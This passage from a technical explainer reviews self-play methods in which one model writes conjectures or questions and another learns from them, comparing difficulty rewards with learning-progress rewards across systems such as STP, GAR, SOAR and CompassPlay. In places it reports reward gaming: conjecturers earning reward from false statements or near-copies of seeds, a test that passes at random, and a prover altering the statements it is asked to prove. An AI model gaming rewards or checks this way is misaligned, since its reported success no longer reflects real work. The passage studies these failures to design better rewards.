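Another option is to train a second model to predict difficulty from the text of a problem. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that predicting average pass rates can be misleading. A predicted rate near one half may describe a problem that the model solves half the time, or it may mean that the predictor cannot tell very easy problems from very hard ones. For example, A and D have an average pass rate of 0.47, almost the same as B's, but their average *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.03, compared with 0.25 for B. *Goldilocks RL* therefore trains its predictor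 on how much the results of a group of attempts vary. All *G* attempts in a group have the same result with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For eight attempts, that is about 92% at a pass rate of 1% and less than 1% at a pass rate of one half.

### What a score of zero can mean

As in the toy example, D could score zero because it is false or because its proof is too hard for the prover to find. It could also score zero because the axioms do not settle it either way. For example, the usual axioms for a group (a set with one operation that can be undone) do not settle whether *ab* always equals *ba*, because this holds in some groups and fails in others.

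The proof assistant gives the same response in all three cases because it checks proofs, not whether statements are true. Each rejection shows only that one attempted proof was wrong. A proof of D's negation would show that D is false, but none of these reward rules includes a search for one. Such a search would find nothing in the group example, where neither the statement nor its negation follows from the axioms.

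Separating impossible statements from hard ones therefore requires judgement from outside the proof assistant. When choosing target problems for SGS, Bailey and colleagues sampled 5,000 machine-translated statements. They had another language model, GPT-5 mini, remove those it judged impossible to prove because of a translation error, which left 3,323.

Giving all unproved conjectures zero is still a sensible precaution. If the reward were 1 − *p* with no exception, D would earn the maximum of 1, and so would every false statement. False statements are easy to write and can never be proved, so the conjecturer could earn the maximum indefinitely by writing nothing else. The drawback is that a true conjecture just beyond the prover's reach earns zero, the same as a false one. If the prover becomes able to prove it five rounds later, the conjecturer receives no credit for proposing it early.

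A proof attempt that scores zero can still be useful. In Minimo's arithmetic runs, the share of conjectures the prover could prove stayed about level and then fell in the last rounds. The prover still kept improving on problems written by people, because the system also learns from what it derives during failed searches. Poesia and colleagues conclude that the ideal behaviour for a conjecturer is unclear, and that generating false conjectures may be good if trying to prove them leads to learning.

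### What the reward depends on

Chen and Li define a success rate, succ(*x*, *f*), as the probability that a prover *f* produces a correct proof of a theorem *x*. A theorem's difficulty therefore depends on the prover. Wang and colleagues measured success rates on 50 statements from GAR's fifth round. The prover succeeded in 7.7% of its attempts before training and 21.8% after.

In the same notation, the difficulty reward for a conjecture *c* in round *t* is *g*(succ(*c*, *f*ₜ)), where *f*ₜ is the prover in that round and *g* is the system's rule. In practice, the system estimates the success rate, and some rules also compare the conjecture with the rest of its batch. Minimo instead uses the likelihood of a proof, also computed with the current prover. None of these rules uses the next prover, *f*ₜ₊₁, so the reward does not depend on any training that follows the scoring.

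The reward therefore depends on the current prover and conjecture, not on what happens after training. Wei and colleagues give an extreme example from software. A model that plants bugs could write a test that randomly passes one time in five, whatever the repairing model does. If the repairing model couldn't find and remove the randomness, the task would keep earning close to the maximum expected reward, but neither model would learn anything from it. A conjecturer can't use this trick because a proof assistant doesn't accept proofs at random, but the reward rules for conjectures also measure how often the prover succeeds rather than what it learns.

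Ordinary conjectures can differ in this way too. *CompassPlay* (2026) observes that tasks with the same success rate can exercise different skills and contribute differently to the abilities people want a model to gain. Suppose the prover succeeds in 4 of 32 attempts on each of two conjectures. One is hard because it needs a long calculation in which the prover often makes mistakes, and the other because it needs induction, which the prover has barely begun to use. Training on the second might help with hundreds of other statements, while training on the first might help only with similar calculations. GAR would give both a reward of 0.88, and STP would place both in its band. To reward them differently, a system would have to estimate how training on each one affects the prover, for example by measuring its improvement afterwards.

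## Rewards based on learning progress

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) defines learning progress on a single goal as the learner's later success rate minus its current one. If a prover proves statements of a certain kind 20% of the time now and 35% of the time after ten more rounds, its progress on them is 0.15.

The idea of rewarding such progress is much older than language models. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an agent that receives reward when its predictions about its surroundings improve. This agent has no reason to keep watching television static, because its predictions of static never improve. A simpler reward for surprise would keep it watching, since static is always unpredictable. Schmidhuber's later design PowerPlay (2011) invents its own problems. It accepts a new problem only when it finds a modified solver that can solve both that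 problem and all the earlier ones.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan brought learning progress into robotics in the 2000s. Their robots divided their experience into regions, tracked how quickly prediction errors fell in each, and favoured actions where errors were falling fastest. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) describes a teacher program that learns to choose sub-tasks for a student program and receives reward for the student's relative improvement. Oudeyer also worked on MAGELLAN, which applies learning progress to agents built from language models.

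### Signed, absolute and predicted progress

If a learner's success rate falls from 80% to 50%, its signed progress is −0.30 and its absolute progress is 0.30. MAGELLAN uses absolute progress, which counts forgetting as well as improvement. This makes sense for a program that decides what to practise next, because a skill that is being forgotten needs attention. But absolute progress would be a poor reward for a conjecturer, because a conjecture that damaged the prover's ability would earn as much as one that improved it by the same amount.

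Rewarding absolute progress also rewards noise in the estimates. Suppose a prover's true pass rate stays at 20%, and the system estimates it from 32 attempts before training and 32 attempts after. The signed difference between the two estimates averages zero, but the absolute difference averages about 0.08.

Both versions require the later success rate, which isn't available when the system has to choose a goal. Gaven and colleagues note that most methods therefore use past progress as a stand-in for future progress. But past progress is a poor predictor at the beginning and end of learning. A prover that has just gone from 60% to 100% on some kind of statement has made a lot of progress but has nothing left to gain. One that has never completed a proof by induction shows no progress, even if a single accepted proof would prepare it for dozens of others.

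A system can instead try to predict progress, for example with a statistical model of how the learner improves or by calculating how one small training step would change its errors. It can also train a copy of the learner on the candidate problems and measure the copy's progress, which is more direct but takes much more compute.

### MAGELLAN: estimating progress over many goals

Even past progress is hard to measure when there are many goals. With 10,000 goals and 32 attempts at each, one measurement takes 320,000 attempts, and the system has to repeat it throughout training. Updating the estimate for a goal only when the learner practises it takes fewer attempts, but this misses transfer, in which practice on one goal improves performance on another. Researchers can sort the goals into groups and track each group's progress, but they need expert knowledge to define the groups, and the method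 ignores transfer between groups.

MAGELLAN trains a language model to estimate the learner's success rate from the text of a goal. The learner is a language model that acts in a text-based world, and the estimator starts as a copy of it. A small network attached to the estimator converts its internal representation of the goal into a probability of success. The system regularly trains the estimator on the goals the learner recently attempted and whether it achieved them. The estimator represents similar goals in similar ways, so a success at one goal also raises its estimates for related goals.

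The system also keeps older versions of the estimator. To calculate progress on a goal, it runs the current version and an old one and takes the absolute difference between their estimates. If the current version gives 55% and the old one 30%, the estimated progress is 0.25. The system picks goals in proportion to their estimated progress, apart from a share that it picks at random. This share starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

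Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a text world they built in which goals fall into hidden families based on common sense. The agent mastered every goal with MAGELLAN, but with the earlier methods it did so only when people supplied extensive expert knowledge. MAGELLAN's estimates also extended to goals the agent had never practised, which helped the agent adapt when the researchers introduced new ones. The estimator worked poorly when they froze its language model and trained only the small network.

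Little-Zoo suits a method that generalises from wording, because its designers built in families of related goals. Wording is a less reliable guide in formal mathematics. The statements *n* + 0 = *n* and *n* + 0 = 0 differ by one symbol, but the first is an axiom of the toy arithmetic and the second is false unless *n* is 0. MAGELLAN also selects from an existing set of goals, whereas a conjecturer must write its own.

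### How difficulty and progress come apart

Suppose a conjecturer learns to write true statements of the form "one of these five numbers divides this 60-digit number", with new numbers each time. Only one of the five works, and the proof has to name it. Suppose also that the prover cannot do the division and never learns to have Lean try all five, which would solve these problems. It then picks one at random and succeeds 20% of the time. Training on an accepted proof gives it the answer for one long number, which doesn't help with the next.

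Suppose the conjecturer can also write statements that need induction. The prover proves these 20% of the time at first but learns quickly. The table compares the two kinds of statement over four rounds. The pass rates are for new statements at the start of each round. The difficulty reward is 1 minus the pass rate, and learning progress is the signed change in the pass rate by the next round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
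|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing: pass rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | |
| Guessing: difficulty reward | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Guessing: learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Induction: pass rate | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% | |
| Induction: difficulty reward | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Induction: learning progress | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |

The difficulty reward does not distinguish the two kinds of statement in the first round, and after that it is higher for the guessing statements. Over four rounds it gives these useless statements more than twice as much as the useful induction statements, and the gap keeps growing because the prover masters induction but never gets better at guessing. STP's selection rule would similarly keep the guessing statements in every round, since 20% is inside its band, and drop the induction statements after the first.

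A reward for progress avoids this only if the system measures progress on suitable problems. If it tested the prover on the same 60-digit number before and after training, the prover could memorise the answer and go from 20% to 100%. The guessing statement would then earn a progress reward of 0.80 too. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains language models as mathematics tutors, reports a similar difficulty. A reward for the student's learning gain may favour either teaching the student or telling them the answer, depending on how the researchers measure learning.

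### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

The Absolute Zero Reasoner writes programming tasks for itself and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. A task might give a program and an input and ask for the output, or give the program and an output and ask for a possible input. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Absolute Zero* that the model learns to propose tasks that maximise its own learning progress. They describe the reward for proposing a task as capturing "the expected improvement" in the model after training on it.

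The formula they use is different. If *r* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the reward is

1 − *r* if *r* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *r* is exactly 0 or 1.

This reward measures difficulty. The system calculates it from the current solver's attempts, without using any later solver. It is nearly the same as GAR's rule and would be 0.80 for the guessing statements in every round.

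Zhao and colleagues argue that a task offers little to learn from if the solver always or never succeeds. This supports giving zero reward in both cases, but it does not show that the solver improves more as *r* falls between those extremes. With eight attempts, a task that the solver completes once earns 0.875 and one that it completes four times earns 0.50, although they write that tasks of moderate difficulty receive the most reward.

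Training on its own programming tasks raised Absolute Zero's average mathematics accuracy by 10.9 points for one 7-billion-parameter model and by 15.2 points for a version specialised in code. But a comparison in *CompassPlay* suggests that the proposer's reward contributed little to this gain. A model whose proposing role received no training reached 55.0% on coding and 48.0% on mathematics, while the same starting model averaged 56.9% and 47.7% with Absolute Zero's reward. The version without the reward had only one run, so these small differences are uncertain. Most of the gain seems to come from solving many checked tasks, whether or not the model is rewarded for proposing them.

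R-Zero, a related system introduced by Huang, Yu and colleagues in 2025, writes questions in words and has no interpreter to check the answers. The solver answers each question several times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that match it, the main part of the reward is 1 − 2|*p* − 1/2|, which is largest when half the answers match and zero when they all do. The reward therefore measures the solver's uncertainty, which is another kind of difficulty, so an ambiguous question could keep earning the maximum without teaching the solver anything.

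### A teacher that earns its student's gains

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOAR, a system that measures improvement. Two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, act as teacher and student. The researchers collected competition problems that this model had failed in all 128 attempts. They used half of these in the training procedure and kept the other half for the final test, which for the MATH dataset meant 359 and 360 problems.

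The teacher never sees the hard problems. Its prompt lists broad topics such as algebra and geometry, and it writes questions together with their answers. At each step of its training, the system does the following:

1. The teacher writes 256 questions, which the system divides into four sets of 64.
2. For each set, four copies of the student train on the questions for ten short steps.
3. Each trained copy attempts 64 of the hard training problems, and so does the untrained student.
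4. The teacher's reward for the set is the trained copies' average accuracy minus the untrained student's accuracy.
5. The system discards the trained copies, and the teacher trains on the four rewards.

If the untrained student solves one of the 64 hard problems and the trained copies solve two on average, every question in the set earns 1/64, or about 0.016. If the copies solve fewer than the untrained student on average, the reward is negative. When the average reward over three steps passes 0.01, the system replaces the student with one of the copies trained on the best set. Sundaram and colleagues call the questions in that set promotion questions. Later questions have to improve this stronger student to earn a positive reward.

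The reward gives the teacher little information to learn from. The threshold of 0.01 is less than the gain from solving one extra problem out of 64, and all 64 questions in a set share one reward, so a useless question gets the same reward as a useful one. The four copies per set reduce the noise, but they are also why training takes so much compute. Each teacher step takes 16 student training runs, so 200 steps take 3,200. One full run occupied 32 GPUs for about 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, for a model with only 3 billion parameters.

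For comparison, the researchers trained other teachers the same way but with a difficulty reward like GAR's, averaged over the 64 questions in a set. They then trained new students on questions from both kinds of teacher together with the hard training problems. The table gives the percentage of hard test problems that a student solved at least once in 32 attempts. HARP is another collection of competition problems.

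| Student's training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Plus 128 questions from difficulty-reward teachers | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| Plus 128 questions from progress-reward teachers | 19.1 | 11.2 |
| Plus promotion questions | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| Plus 6,750 problems written by people | 22.0 | 16.2 |

The first row is above zero even though the model had failed every problem 128 times. Sundaram and colleagues explain that the model could still succeed on new attempts. For example, a problem that the model solves on average once in 400 attempts would have a 73% chance of passing the filter, and the model would have about an 8% chance of solving it in 32 new attempts.

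On MATH, the promotion questions gave the student 75% of the gain it got from the much larger human-written set. They also helped on OlympiadBench, which was not used to train the teachers. Students solved 6.9% of its hard problems after training on hard problems alone, 10.6% with promotion questions from the MATH runs, and 12.0% with those from the HARP runs. Students given questions from the difficulty-reward teachers solved 9.1%.

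The advantage over the difficulty reward is less certain than the averages suggest. On MATH, the averages differed by 5 points, but the standard deviation was 7.5 points with the difficulty reward and 3.7 with the progress reward. Only three teachers used the difficulty reward. One produced questions that led to little or no progress on any of the three collections, while the other two were sometimes highly effective. The experiment therefore gives evidence that a progress reward is more reliable, but weaker evidence that it always produces better questions.

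Teachers trained with the difficulty reward also wrote less varied questions. Sundaram and colleagues estimated the effective number of distinct ideas in 128 questions at about 35 for the untrained model, 32 to 35 for the progress-reward teachers, and 11 for the difficulty-reward teachers. A teacher can keep earning the difficulty reward with one reliable type of question, much as with the guessing statements. Under the progress reward, a type of question stops earning reward once it no longer helps the student with the hard problems.

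Another control had no teacher but gave the student four times as many attempts at each hard problem during training. This raised the student's MATH result from 9.6% to 12.4%, well short of 19%. But the control probably used far less computing than training a teacher, so it doesn't show what the student would have achieved with equal computing. In a later talk, *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, Sundaram names computing cost as a main limitation and mentions new results in which models with 8 billion parameters showed the same trends.

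SOAR checks only final answers, and it checks them against answers supplied by the teacher. Another language model judged that only 33% of the promotion questions had correct answers, compared with 55% of those from the difficulty-reward teachers. Some questions made no sense, such as one that asked for "the value of x" in a formula defining a function of *x*. They could still help a stuck student, perhaps by making it practise relevant techniques. A proof assistant would reject every attempt at such a question.

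### Estimating progress without a trial run

*CompassPlay* replaces the trial training with a calculation. For each problem that the solver has managed to solve, the system computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers describing how the solver's error on the solution would change with each of its parameters. It computes another gradient for a set of reference problems that represent what people want the solver to learn. If **g** is the gradient for the new problem, **h** is the reference gradient and η is the size of a small training step, then one step on the new problem reduces the reference error by about

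η (**g** · **h**).

The dot product **g** · **h** multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. A problem can score highly just because its gradient is large, so the system divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which makes the reward the cosine of the angle between them. The reward is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if a step on the new problem would leave the reference error about the same, and negative if the step would increase it.

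For example, a solver might have only two parameters and a reference gradient of (4, 3). Two problems with the same pass rate could have gradients of (3, 4) and (3, −4). The first would get a reward of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the second would get (12 − 12)/25 = 0.

With 32 MATH problems as the reference, this reward raised average accuracy in Absolute Zero's setting from 56.9% to 58.4% on coding and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics. Computing the gradients increased the compute for a run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. When each method had used 69 GPU-hours, the lead was less than one point on either subject. *CompassPlay* also reports a new implementation of SOAR that used 109 GPU-hours and finished below the starting model. This was a single run of only 20 teacher steps and differed from the original method in several ways, so it is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how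 well it works.

The method has been harder to apply to theorem proving. In the Lean experiment, each conjecture came from a seed theorem that the prover had already proved, and the seed's proof supplied the reference gradient. The conjecturer could see the seed and learned to copy it, because a copy has almost the same gradient. By round 75, 96% of the conjectures eligible for reward were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the conjecture differed from its seed reduced that share to below 0.5%.

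With that correction, the system proved as many target problems in 93 rounds as it did with a difficulty reward in 150, using 40% less computing. After 150 rounds it had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 targets, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. Each method had one run, so the final difference of 21 theorems could easily be due to chance. Because the reference here was a theorem the prover could already prove, the reward is a weaker guide to progress on unsolved targets than SOAR's measured gain.

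### Variants of problems the model mostly solves

SOAR and *CompassPlay* use the reward to find useful problems. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Question Begets Question*, instead tested directly which level of difficulty leads to the most improvement. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems in the style of AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number. Another model, GPT-5 mini, wrote the new problems and did not learn from the results, so this is not self-play in the full sense.

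In each of 20 rounds, the system used problems that the student had solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts as seeds. GPT-5 mini wrote variants that required the same skill in a different form. For example, a problem about the zeros at the end of 100! in base 10 could become one about base 12, where the student has to count factors of both 2 and 3. The student trained on 300 variants per round, and those it then solved 8 to 15 times became the next seeds.

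Bao and colleagues repeated the procedure with harder seeds, which the student had solved 1 to 7 times, and with a mixture of the original and harder seeds. They tested the final models on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 competitions. Ordinary training on about 1,000 past AIME problems gave 11.5% accuracy.

| Times the student had solved the seed, out of 16 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 to 15 | 16.5% |
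| 1 to 7 | 11.4% |
| 1 to 15 | 11.9% |

The model trained on the harder seeds reached 14.2% halfway through training but then lost the gain. The final gap of about five points is three problems out of 60. Bao and colleagues tested each final model three times but trained only one model per condition, so another training run could give a different gap.

The result appears to contradict the preference for barely provable conjectures in STP and GAR. *OpenSIR* (2025), which trains a teacher and a student on mathematics, also favours easier problems and treats a 70% success rate as the best target.

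Separating seeds from training problems resolves part of the conflict. Bao and colleagues used mostly solved problems as seeds but preferred variants that the student solved about half the time. The student therefore practised moderately hard problems that built on skills it nearly had. STP also starts from statements the prover has already proved, and it favours new conjectures with low pass rates.

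The training methods differ too. Bao and colleagues' student compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem. STP's prover learns only from accepted proofs, and Bailey and colleagues explain that SGS's prover does too, so a lower pass rate may suit both provers.

Among the tests of these systems, only the Lean experiment in *CompassPlay* involved proving theorems. The rest used problems with answers to check. A student can reach the right number on an AIME problem through faulty reasoning that a proof assistant would reject, so a success rate of one half may not mean the same thing for a prover.

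## What the prover gains from its own conjectures

A conjecture can improve the prover only through the training data from attempts to prove it. Researchers have measured these gains on both the systems' own conjectures and theorems written by people.

### How a proof becomes training data

Minimo builds proofs one step at a time, and each step of a finished proof becomes an example that teaches its network what to do in that situation. The same network also learns to estimate how promising an unfinished proof is. It learns this from situations that led to the proof, labelled as successes, and a random sample of other situations, labelled as failures.

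STP's prover writes whole proofs, so each accepted proof is a single training example. Dong and Ma divide a statement's weight among its proofs, so a conjecture with 15 accepted proofs counts about as much as a conjecture with one. Shorter proofs get more weight. In the Lean run, proofs that Lean could check quickly also got more weight, because checking proofs had taken twice as long as generating them in early trials.

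STP's prover trains only on proofs from the last three rounds, so over many rounds it may forget techniques it learned earlier. Dong and Ma therefore periodically retrain the original model on all the correct proofs so far. They retrain it once more at the end, using up to 16 proofs of each statement whose pass rate is at most 1/4.

### Hindsight relabelling

Minimo learns from failed proof searches through hindsight relabelling, which replaces the original goal with a statement the search did prove. Poesia and colleagues adapted the idea from Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 reinforcement learning method.

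In Minimo's searches, a forward step derives a new fact from known ones, and a backward step changes the goal. Suppose the conjecture is that "A and B" implies C, which is false in general. The search begins with a backward step that assumes "A and B" and leaves C as the goal. Forward steps then derive A, B, "A or C" and finally "B and A", but never C.

The system can still pick out "B and A" and trace the path back to the last backward step, where the assumption came in. That path proves that "B and A" follows from "A and B". The system deletes the step that derived "A or C", which the proof does not need. It keeps the result only if the statement is new, since otherwise facts such as 0 = 0 would fill the training data. A single search can yield hundreds of new true statements.

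Dong and Ma doubt that such statements can improve a prover much. They expect the difficulty of the existing problem set to remain the limit, because statements recovered from failed attempts are probably easier than the ones the prover was trying to prove. This objection applies less to Minimo, which has no fixed problem set. Its recovered statements also train the conjecturer, which can then write harder ones.

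Poesia and colleagues wanted the conjectures to stay about equally hard for the current prover. When they trained the system without relabelling, the provable conjectures became easy in all three domains, and the conjecturer never returned to harder ones. The researchers attribute this to a lack of information, because without relabelling the conjecturer learns from a failed search only that time ran out. The comparison measured how hard the conjectures were, so it does not show how much relabelling helps the prover prove theorems written by people.

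### Minimo's results

The three domains were arithmetic, group theory and propositional logic, which covers the rules for words such as "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Each run had five rounds of 200 conjectures, for a total of 1,000, which is very few by later standards. After each round, the prover generally assigned higher probabilities to the proofs of new conjectures than its earlier versions did, although the gains shrank in the final rounds. Its proofs also became longer.

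| Domain | Average steps, first round | Average steps, last round | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |

Longer proofs are weak evidence of progress, because wordier conjectures also need longer proofs. Poesia and colleagues also tested the prover on theorems from two human sources. One was a list of 35 theorems of propositional logic in Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*. The other was the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to write Lean proofs about arithmetic. They used only the 10 levels that a player can solve from the axioms alone, because Minimo cannot reuse a theorem as a lemma.

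The prover's success rate on both sets rose as it trained on its own conjectures. It proved four of Kleene's theorems only after the last round. One is that if "A and B" implies C, then A implies that B implies C. In the game, only the final version proved that *s*(*n*) + *m* = *s*(*n* + *m*) for all *n* and *m*, where *s* is the successor function. That proof needs induction on *m* rather than *n*, and then several rewriting steps.

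The system received none of these theorems during training, so this is evidence of a gain beyond its own conjectures. But the tests are small, with each level of the game worth ten percentage points, and the prover is compared only with its earlier versions. A comparison with a prover trained on randomly generated conjectures would show how much the conjecturer's own training contributed.

### STP and expert iteration

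STP ran on a much larger scale, generating 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs over 48 rounds in Lean. By the end, it had proved about 25,400 statements, or 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. From their hand-checked sample of unproved statements, Dong and Ma estimate that a perfect prover could prove between 38.7% and 68.5% of the collection. By that estimate, STP had proved between 42% and 74% of the provable statements.

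InternLM2.5-StepProver held the previous best result on LeanWorkbook, 13.2%. STP more than doubled this figure, but the two systems differed in too many ways for the comparison to show what the conjectures contributed. InternLM2.5-StepProver used a different language model and searched for proofs one step at a time. STP also started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that had already trained on LeanWorkbook through expert iteration.

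A better test is Dong and Ma's own comparison, in which expert iteration started from the same model and had the same number of attempts per round. Expert iteration made 64 attempts at each unproved statement, while STP made 32 and used the other half of its budget on conjectures. STP proved more of LeanWorkbook for the same number of generated proofs. STP also did better than an improved version of expert iteration that retried statements it had already proved and limited how many proofs of each it trained on.

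In the Isabelle experiment, Dong and Ma took two saved versions of the model from different points in an STP run and continued training each with expert iteration instead. STP proved more than expert iteration both times, which makes it less likely that its advantage depended on one favourable starting point.

The conjectures seem to help because they give the prover far more correct proofs to learn from. In the Isabelle run, 2.5 million attempts produced 131 correct proofs, which covered less than 0.2% of the roughly 79,000 statements still unproved, but the prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures. STP allows at most as many conjectures as unproved statements. If the run reached that limit, the conjectures supplied at least 37,000 correct proofs.

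A large number of proofs could still be useless for training if they were all easy or alike. Dong and Ma measured how much the proofs of conjectures helped by repeating the final retraining without them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within 128 attempts. ProofNet contains 186 theorems from undergraduate textbooks.

| Prover | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.4 | 15.9 |
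| Retrained without proofs of conjectures | 58.3 | 17.4 |
| Retrained with proofs of conjectures | 61.2 | 19.5 |

The proofs of conjectures added 2.9 points on miniF2F, or about seven problems, and 2.1 points on ProofNet, or about four. Repeated measurements varied by less than a point, so the difference is probably more than sampling noise. The difference also understates the conjectures' contribution, because the middle row still includes proofs of LeanWorkbook statements from the self-play run, and the prover found some of those only because it had trained on conjectures.

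### GAR and its successive batches

Wang and colleagues measured how much harder GAR's conjectures became. They took 50 conjectures from each of five successive batches and gave them to two versions of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, one without GAR training and one trained with GAR up to that round. Each version made 16 attempts per conjecture. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Batch | Untrained prover | Trained prover |
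|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 23.7 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 21.8 |

The untrained prover's falling success could mean that the conjectures became harder or that more of them were false. False conjectures cannot explain the whole pattern, because no prover could prove them and the trained one still succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts. By the fifth batch, the trained prover succeeded almost three times as often as the untrained one, so it had become better at the kind of problem its system was writing.

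The gains on human-written problems were smaller. With 32 attempts per problem, GAR raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B from 70.49% to 74.18% on miniF2F (nine more problems) and from 22.58% to 25.81% on ProofNet (six more). These scores count problems solved at least once, so they are not directly comparable with the success rates in the table.

Wang and colleagues also gave Goedel-Prover-V2-8B the same amount of reinforcement learning on existing problems instead of fused ones. The model then solved 77.46% of miniF2F, one problem fewer than before the training, whereas training with GAR let it solve six more. They suggest that the model had already had so much reinforcement learning that it could learn little more from a fixed problem set. The two methods differ by only seven problems, so another training run could change the gap noticeably.

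Wang and colleagues also removed GAR's penalty for altering statements and measured the share of statements that the prover altered in at least one of its 16 attempts. This share rose from 43% to 74% over five measurements, but stayed below 40% when the penalty was in place. Without the penalty, a rising success rate could partly reflect statements that the prover had made easier, unless the checking program rejects altered statements, as it did in the benchmark tests.

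### Where the benchmarks stand now

All these scores are now mainly of historical interest. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) reports that the best result on miniF2F rose from 29.2% in 2021 to 99.6% in 2025. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) attributes the 99.6% to ByteDance's Seed-Prover and describes the benchmark as saturated.

Results on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a competition for North American undergraduates, have changed even more. STP solved 8 of the 644 problems then in the collection, with 3,200 attempts at each, which was the best result at the time for a system that writes whole proofs. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the January 2026 ranking, in which the leading system had solved 668 of 672 problems. By October, according to Manrique and colleagues, four systems had reported solving all 672.

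One system that solved all of them used no specially trained prover. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, gave Anthropic's general-purpose model Opus 5 tools for searching Lean's library and checking its work. The average cost was $4.72 per problem. Solving competition problems therefore no longer requires a prover trained by self-play. The STP and GAR experiments are still informative because they compare training methods on the same starting model, but they cannot show whether conjecturing would help a model that already solves every problem in the test.

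### A theory of how the loop can grow

Chen and Li ask when such a system could keep adding to the theorems it can prove. They treat theorems as points in a network, called the theorem graph, whose edges join theorems of similar difficulty. They fix a success rate *p*, such as 1/2. Two theorems can share an edge only if, for every prover in the class under study, its success rates on the two differ by at most *p*/2.

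The conjecturer in this theory is a random walk, which moves from a theorem to one of its neighbours at random. One round has the following steps:

1. The prover trains on theorems with known proofs until its success rate is at least *p* on all but a small share ε of them.
2. The conjecturer moves from each training theorem to a random neighbour.
3. The prover attempts the neighbours. If it had a success rate of at least 1/2 on the original theorem, it has at least 1/4 on the neighbour, so it needs four attempts on average at most.
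4. The neighbours and their new proofs become the next training set, apart from those with a success rate below *p*/2.

The number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially if the graph is infinite and well connected. The graph is well connected if, for every finite set of theorems, the number of edges leading out of the set is at least 1/κ times the sum of the theorems' edge counts, where κ is the same for every set. This prevents the walk from getting stuck in a region with few exits.

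For example, suppose the graph is a tree in which every theorem has three neighbours. In a connected set of *n* theorems, the neighbour counts add up to 3*n*. The *n* − 1 edges inside the set each count twice, which leaves *n* + 2 edges leading out. That is more than a third of the total, so the condition holds with κ = 3. The condition fails for an infinite chain, where each theorem has two neighbours. A stretch of *n* theorems has a total of 2*n* but only two edges leading out, so the share shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

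When the condition holds, Chen and Li prove that after *t* rounds, the number of theorems on which the prover's success rate is at least *p* is, with high probability, at least

*C* × *g*^(2*t*), where *g* = (1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)).

The constant *C* depends on the starting theorems. In the tree, *g* is above 1 only if ε is below about 5.6%. If ε is 1%, the guaranteed number grows by about 10% per round. Starting from 1,000 equally likely theorems, it would reach about 90,000 after 48 rounds, the length of STP's Lean run.

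This counts the theorems the prover could prove if given them, rather than those it has already proved. STP generated about 75,000 conjectures per round, so its list of proved conjectures could grow by only a roughly constant amount each round. The theorem also involves no difficulty reward, and the random walk is not trained. The result therefore gives conditions under which a fixed conjecturer would be enough, but does not explain why the rewards in STP or GAR help.

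### Why the count can rise without diversity

A prover could keep adding similar theorems, such as ever more complicated arithmetic problems. Chen and Li therefore propose a second quantity, which counts every theorem within τ steps of one the prover can prove, meaning that the prover might reduce it to a familiar theorem in at most τ steps of reasoning. If one prover knows six theorems from a single cluster and another knows three from each of two clusters, the second has more theorems within reach.

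They also define a diversity score for the training set. Let the random walk take τ steps from the training theorems, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability that it ends at theorem *x*. Let π(*x*) be the share of time a very long walk spends at *x*. The score is 1 divided by the sum of *q*(*x*)²/π(*x*) over all theorems, and its maximum is 1.

Suppose there are two clusters of 100 theorems each and a long walk visits all 200 equally often, so π is 1/200 for each. Suppose also that τ steps spread the walk evenly over a cluster but rarely take it to the other one. If all the training theorems are in one cluster, *q* is 1/100 for each theorem there, the sum is 2, and the score is 1/2. If they are split equally between the clusters, *q* is 1/200 for every theorem and the score is 1. Chen and Li prove that a higher score guarantees more theorems within reach. If the prover has mastered its training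 set, the guarantee here is 100 theorems with a score of 1/2 and 200 with a score of 1.

They use the score to design a conjecturer that favours neighbours leading to other clusters. For certain idealised graphs with clusters of *M* theorems, where each theorem has *r* edges to other clusters, they show that this conjecturer's guaranteed exploration time is shorter by a factor of about *M*/*r*², up to a constant. With 1,000 theorems per cluster and five outside edges per theorem, *M*/*r*² is 40.

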